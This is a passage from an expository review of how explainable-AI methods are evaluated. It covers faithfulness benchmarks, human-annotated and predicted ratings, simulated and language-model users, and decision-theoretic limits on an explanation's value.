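Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness usually necessary for an explanation that claims to describe a model, but rarely sufficient. This supports using benchmarks as a first filter, to discard methods that fail basic tests before running a user study. For example, a method fails if it assigns importance to random numbers the model ignores. Chen and Talwalkar similarly recommend narrowing down the options with less resource-intensive evaluations, then testing the remaining ones with real users.

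A study that compares ten attribution methods with a placebo and with no explanation needs 768 people, at 64 per group. If a benchmark first eliminates seven of the methods, the study needs 320. Testing fewer methods also reduces the risk that a useless one appears to work by chance. If ten useless methods each have a 5% chance of appearing to work, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one appears to work is 40%. With three methods, it is 14%.

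A method that passes a benchmark may still be useless. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that correctly highlights a lesion on a mammogram after the radiologist has already found it. The heatmap is faithful to the model, but it doesn't help the radiologist make a diagnosis or decide what to do next. Similarly, a loan applicant could be told correctly that she would have been approved if she were older, but she can't act on that explanation.

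The filter can also reject good methods if its reference answer uses a convention that doesn't match the user's question.

The pass mark should also be lenient, because Baer and colleagues' experiment with curves supports rejecting methods with large errors but not choosing the method with the highest score.

### When an explanation does not have to be correct

Moshkovitz and colleagues mention an exception to the requirement for faithfulness. Someone who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output may not need an explanation that describes how the model produced it.

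For example, a chatbot might tell someone that a museum opens at nine and cite the museum's website, even though the model produced the answer from memory. The citation misrepresents how the model reached its answer, so it would fail a correctness benchmark that checked it. But the person can still open the website and check the time. This works whether or not the model used the website, as long as the website is accurate.

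The exception does not cover people who need to know what the model did. An auditor checking whether a lender's model relies on a protected characteristic could reach the wrong conclusion from an unfaithful explanation, even if every loan decision was right. Such an explanation could also mislead a developer who wants to fix the model.

Unfaithful signals can also stop helping users. Users of Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system learn to trust the model when they see highlighted content words. If the model later began to make mistakes on a new kind of text and the system still highlighted content words, users would confidently accept those mistakes. A correctness benchmark would not reveal this problem, because it would give the highlights a bad score both before and after the change. Researchers would have to repeat the user study on the new text to detect it.

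## Can a benchmark be built that includes the user and the task?

Repeating a user study for every new explanation method and kind of data would be slow and expensive, so several research groups have tried to collect or simulate people's responses and turn them into a score that a computer can reuse. Fixing the user and the task in advance avoids the problem that no single ranking suits everyone. However, the resulting score is a proxy for people's performance, and researchers can only find out how accurate it is by comparing it with results from real people.

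### Asking people to mark the right answer

The simplest way to include people is to let them supply the reference answer. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, showed 1,100 photographs and 400 texts to online workers. For each photograph, ten workers drew around the areas that best explained why it showed, say, a cat. The combined drawing gives a pixel more weight if more workers included it. Workers often picked out an animal's face, whereas an ordinary outline of the animal gives the face and the tail equal weight. A saliency map's score is 1 minus its average per-pixel difference from the combined drawing.

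To check this score, Mohseni and colleagues asked 200 other people to rate Grad-CAM maps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the new score and at 0.27 with a score based on plain outlines. The drawings brought the benchmark closer to people's opinions, but the new score still accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the ratings. Some of the mismatch may come from the ratings themselves, because people were more critical of maps that missed part of the animal than of maps that highlighted the background.

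This benchmark measures plausibility, and Mohseni and colleagues state that they do not intend it to measure fidelity to the model. They erased everything the workers had drawn outside the object, to correct for unsteady hands. A map that correctly highlighted the snow behind a wolf would therefore score poorly against these drawings, as it would against the hand-drawn boxes in Nguyen and colleagues' study. The workers also had no decision to make, so the benchmark includes what people expect of an explanation but not what they need from one.

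### Learning to predict people's ratings

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, asked 24 annotators for their opinions of explanations that 20 methods produced for image classifiers. The annotators answered six questions, such as whether the explanation was easy to understand and whether it matched how they would explain the label themselves. Five people judged each explanation, which produced about 633,000 ratings. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the most common rating from the explanation and the label.

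The researchers tested the network on images and methods it had not seen in training, as a developer with a new method would need to do. Its predictions had a rank correlation of up to 0.50 with people's ratings of whether the explanation matched their own, but only 0.25 with their ratings of how easy it was to understand. The network is still far from replacing human raters. A single annotator's ratings had correlations of 0.84 and 0.72 with the most common rating, although that annotator's own vote probably helped determine it.

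It also gives developers something to exploit. Kazmierczak and colleagues modified RISE, the method that hides random parts of an input, so that the weight of each random mask was:

weight = λ × predicted rating + (1 − λ) × model's output

With λ = 0, this is ordinary RISE. With λ = 1, the map depends only on what people are likely to approve of, and in the paper's examples it highlighted spurious areas and left out others. The researchers warn that such a map neglects how the model behaves, and they suggest using the predicted rating together with a faithfulness metric. Using both would help catch maps that people like but that misdescribe the model, though it would not show whether a map is useful, because none of the annotators used an explanation to do a task.

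### Training a stand-in for the user

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, built their benchmark around a task. They train a machine learning model, which they call an agent, to answer the questions that people would face in a user study:

1. Choose a question with a known answer, such as "Would the model's output rise if this feature increased?"
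2. Generate many examples of what a participant would see, including the case, the prediction and the explanation.
3. Train the agent on some of these examples, together with the right answers.
4. Measure its accuracy on new examples, and repeat the process for each type of explanation.

If the agent does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably contains little extra information about that question, and researchers can save the cost of testing it on people.

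Chen and colleagues ran their own user studies for two tasks, with 20 crowdworkers for each type of explanation. One task was the "what if" question above. In the other, people had to tell whether a model's training data contained a fault, which the researchers had created by replacing the ages of 10% of high earners with the average age. The table includes generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each feature, so the curves serve as the explanation.

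| Explanation | "What if": agent | "What if": people | Data fault: agent | Data fault: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agent identified the helpful explanations in both tasks. People did significantly better with LIME than with anything else on the "what if" question, and significantly better with SHAP or a GAM than with LIME when looking for the fault. In a third comparison, with an earlier forward simulation study by Hase and Bansal, the explanations also ranked in the same order for the agent and for people.

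These results are also good evidence that rankings reverse between tasks in practice. No fixed score could have ranked LIME and SHAP correctly for both tasks. The result for the "what if" question makes sense, because LIME's coefficients estimate how the output changes near the case, which Shapley values don't reliably show.

The agent's accuracy poorly predicts how well people will do. With LIME, the agent answered nearly every "what if" question correctly, while people got almost a third of them wrong. Small differences in the agent's accuracy can also mislead. On the same task, the agent did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, but people did slightly (not significantly) worse. Chen and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look only for clear differences and to use the agent to decide what to test on people.

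People do worse than the agent partly because it doesn't share their limits on attention. It could process 1,000 cases and their explanations at once, whereas the crowdworkers needed scatter plots that summarised them. An agent that receives only the numbers would also give the same score to a clear chart and a confusing one.

### Simulating how people reason

In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) tried to build human limits into the simulation. They first asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's output from five features. When the students saw attributions with plus and minus signs, they all roughly added up the bars and chose the side with the larger total. When they saw importance scores without signs, their strategies varied. Some recalled earlier cases with similar values for the most important features. Others looked for patterns in the scores and ignored the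 features' values, which is a mistake because a feature's importance for a prediction depends on its value.

CoAX is a computer model of these strategies. For those that rely on memory, each earlier case votes for its own label, with a weight of:

weight = e^(−αd) / √t

Here d is how much the earlier case differs from the new one, t is the time since the person saw the earlier case, and α controls how quickly the weight falls as cases become less similar. A case from four minutes ago counts half as much as an equally similar case from one minute ago. The program drops cases once they are too old.

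The researchers then gave a similar task to 335 people online, using data on wine, forests and incomes, and fitted CoAX to each person's answers. For people who saw signed attributions, CoAX gave a typical probability of 0.73 to the answer the person chose, compared with 0.65 for the best of three standard machine learning models. For people who saw unsigned importance scores, the figures were 0.68 and 0.55, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip.

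CoAX's advantage is less clear on a measure that penalises models for having more adjustable parameters. A simple neural network scored better for signed attributions (21.3, against 25.7 for CoAX; lower is better), and CoAX was only slightly ahead in the other conditions.

Simulated groups of people also had almost the same accuracy as the real groups, with a correlation of 0.988. But the researchers took the simulated people's strategies and parameters from those same participants, so the correlation shows that CoAX can reproduce results it was fitted to. A harder test would be to predict how people will do with a new type of explanation before running the study. Bin Rawshan and colleagues have simulated some untested situations, such as cases with up to nine features, but they present the results as hypotheses and say that firm conclusions still require real users.

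CoAX is more informative than a single score because it can suggest why an explanation fails. Of the sessions that showed unsigned importance scores, 22–35% best matched a strategy that ignored the scores. A designer might respond by showing the signs or adding a short tutorial.

However, CoAX covers only forward simulation, and adding up the bars is almost enough to pass that test. If an attribution has local accuracy, people can get the answer from the total without knowing much about the model. People who trained with explanations did seem to learn something, because they generally still did better after the explanations were removed than people who had never seen any. CoAX does not address whether they would make better decisions.

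### Language models as users and judges

Researchers can use a language model in place of users, which requires no new data from people. For *VirtualXAI* (2025), Makridis, Koukos and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 life stories, then selected 100 and had the language model fill in questionnaires about explanations as each character. In nearly every field, the characters gave the highest ratings to partial dependence plots, curves that show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. The paper's conclusion treats these ratings as those of end users. But Makridis and colleagues report no comparison with real people, so the ratings are evidence about GPT-4o-mini, and nobody knows whether a loan applicant would agree with them.

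*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's ratings of explanations with people's ratings. GPT-5.4 rated explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, such as clarity and faithfulness, while playing a machine learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. This produced 17,252 sets of ratings. The researchers also asked 48 people to rate explanations of predictions about a telephone company's customer. The rank correlation between the average human and GPT-5.4 ratings was 0.69 across 32 pairs, one for each of the eight qualities of four text explanations.

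This figure says little about whether GPT-5.4 can choose between explanations. Suppose people and a language model give these ratings to two explanations:

| Rating | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of A | 6 | 5 |
| Clarity of B | 5 | 6 |
| Actionability of A | 3 | 2 |
| Actionability of B | 2 | 3 |

People rate A higher than B on both qualities, while the language model rates B higher. The rank correlation across the four pairs is still 0.6, because both people and the model give the explanations higher scores for clarity than for actionability.

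The correlations for individual qualities in the real study avoid this problem, and they ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability. The actionability question was about how much the explanation would help someone take the right next step, so it is the closest of the eight to usefulness. Each correlation comes from only four explanations, so the negative one is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 gets actionability wrong, but the study provides no evidence that it gets actionability right.

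The study also did not test whether GPT-5.4 rated explanations as real people in each role would. The researchers averaged its ratings over all four roles before comparing them with people's, so they could have missed a simulated manager whose ratings were nothing like a real manager's.

GPT-5.4 also had little basis for judging faithfulness, because it could not run the model. It saw the explanation and some background, including the type of model and the name of the explanation method. Its faithfulness ratings for SHAP and LIME correlated at only −0.13 with a deletion test, but at 0.75 with a measure of how stable the feature rankings were. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues suggest that the 0.75 correlation may partly reflect a general difference between the two methods, since SHAP was both more stable and more highly rated. GPT-5.4 may also have learned SHAP's reputation from its training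 data.

The researchers recommend using the ratings for large-scale screening before targeted studies with people. Screening with Chen and colleagues' agent has better support, because they tested its choices against people's accuracy on a task.

### Making a language model act on an explanation

A language model can also use an explanation, which is harder than rating it. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), Kim, Mun and colleagues introduced a benchmark in which the models being explained play Crafter, a survival game. They trained three players with different rewards. One looks for diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. In each of 41 scenarios, a user asks a question such as why the player is making a pickaxe instead of a sword, and an explanation method answers it.

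A language model then reads the answer and writes five predictions about what the player would do if the situation were different. If the answer is that the player wants iron, for example, one prediction might be about what the player would do with no iron nearby. The computer makes each change and runs the player, and the score is the share of predictions that come true.

Fluent writing does not help much on this test. One system wrote explanations that scored 0.99 for fluency and relevance, but only 0.17 of the predictions came true. The researchers' own method checks the claims in a draft by changing the situation and running the player, then removes the claims that fail. It scored 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best existing approach. Part of this lead may come from the method's similarity to the test, which also changes the situation and observes the player.

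The unfamiliar players address the problem of prior knowledge that Poché and colleagues found in forward simulation. On three familiar tabular datasets, a language model with no tools for examining the predictive model scored 0.74, more than the researchers' method (0.70). It could often guess what a typical model would do. When the researchers retrained the reoffending model with the number of prior crimes left out, the language model's score on that dataset fell from 0.78 to 0.54, close to chance.

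Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation with a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes the player's whole strategy. They also say they did not test the benchmark with people. A language model can turn a long explanation into five predictions, but a person might skim it and miss the claim that mattered. The benchmark includes the user's question and is a demanding test of whether the answer is true, but it provides no evidence yet about what the user would understand.

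### How much could any explanation help?

Guo and colleagues begin with the decision instead of the explanation. Once researchers have specified the possible actions, the information available and the payoffs, they can calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do and compare people's results with that upper limit.

Suppose a lender earns $1,000 from each loan that a borrower repays and loses $3,000 on each default. Half of the applicants are strong and repay 95% of the time, and the other half are weak and repay 65% of the time. On average, 80% repay. Someone who knows only this average should lend to everyone, for an average profit of:

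0.80 × $1,000 − 0.20 × $3,000 = $200 per applicant

An ideal decision-maker who can tell from the application which applicants are strong would do better. Lending to a strong applicant earns an average of $800, and lending to a weak one loses $400. The best policy is to lend only to the strong half, which earns an average of $400 per applicant.

Suppose that real loan officers, who see the application and the model's prediction, approve 90% of strong applicants and 60% of weak ones. In a randomised experiment, officers who also see an explanation still approve 90% of strong applicants but only 40% of weak ones.

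| Who decides | Average profit per applicant |
|---|---|
| Ideal decision-maker who knows only the average | $200 |
| Officers without the explanation | $240 |
| Officers with the explanation | $280 |
| Ideal decision-maker who sees the application | $400 |

The information in the applications is worth up to $200 per applicant ($400 minus $200). Guo and colleagues call this the theoretic value of explanation. The officers' own decisions already capture $40 of it, leaving $160. The explanation's measured effect is $40, a quarter of that remainder. Without the upper limit, nobody could tell whether $40 was a small part of the possible improvement or nearly all of it.

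The $400 limit is a property of the task. It would be the same for SHAP, LIME or random highlighting, because the ideal decision-maker needs no explanation. The limit therefore can't show which explanation is best, or whether any of them will help.

A benchmark that includes the user and the task can show that a task is unsuitable for testing explanations. If strong applicants repaid 83% of the time and weak ones 77%, and lending to either group was profitable, the ideal decision-maker would lend to everyone, whether or not they saw the applications. Officers who had been refusing good applicants might still improve with an explanation, but a one-line instruction to approve everyone would work at least as well.

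Researchers can also calculate what an ideal decision-maker could achieve with only the explanation. For biopsy decisions, Guo and colleagues found that similar past cases conveyed more than LIME or SHAP did, but all the explanations conveyed much less than the patient's full information. They caution that this ranking may not match how much each explanation helps people in practice.

Guo and colleagues applied their approach to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. Without explanations, their decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain. LIME heatmaps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, and the margins of error overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have had nothing to do with which words LIME highlighted. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews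 were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost nothing that people's own decisions had missed, and their measured effects ranged from −2 to +1 points. Guo and colleagues say their calculations would have predicted this failure, though they did the calculations after the results were known.

The ideal decision-maker serves only as a standard for comparison. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), which uses a similar approach, notes that it does not require real people to reason in this ideal way. But the standard can be too low. For instance, an officer who knows about an applicant's bank account abroad might do better than an ideal decision-maker who sees only the application. Guo and colleagues suggest giving the ideal decision-maker the officers' decisions as well. If that improves the result, the officers know something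 that isn't in the application, and the higher figure becomes the limit.

The payoffs can also be wrong or incomplete. In a comment on Jessica Hullman's account of the work, a reader imagined a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender made her job less secure. The officer might approve the loan even if it was likely to lose money. The explanation would then have made the decision worse as measured by profit. Hullman agreed that a fuller theory should cover cases where researchers have misspecified the decision.

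This is the most complete attempt to include the task, and it supports the claim that benchmark datasets can't establish usefulness. The limit can be calculated from the dataset, but measuring the explanation's effect on people still requires an experiment. Hullman recommends calculating the limit first, then checking how much people's unaided decisions could improve, and running the experiment only if both figures are large enough.

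### Validating a metric for one task

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose validating automated metrics for a specific task. For the lender, researchers might create 30 versions of an explanation with a wide range of scores on a metric, and measure how much each version improves loan officers' decisions. If higher-scoring versions reliably led to better decisions, developers could use the metric to screen new explanations for that task.

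With 20 officers per version, this would require 600 officers, far more than most user studies recruit. Using fewer versions would save money but make the result less informative, as in Colin and colleagues' comparison of six methods. The cost could be worthwhile for a common task such as reading chest X-rays, where many developers might use the metric, but it would be hard to justify for a decision that only one company makes.

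A validated metric would come closer than anything else here to a benchmark for usefulness, but a good score would indicate only that an explanation was likely to help officers like those in the study make this kind of loan decision. Researchers would need to validate the metric separately for auditors, and might need to do so again for the same officers if the model became less accurate, since overreliance would then cause more errors. They would also have to repeat the validation from time to time, because developers could learn to raise the score without improving the explanation, as happened with the predicted ratings when λ was 1.

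Another option is to standardise the experiment but still test explanations on people. In 2025, researchers at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science seminars, worked on reusable study designs. A design for the loan task could fix the applications, instructions, placebo and payoffs so that results from different laboratories were comparable. Testing each new explanation would still require new officers, because those who had already seen the applications might remember them.
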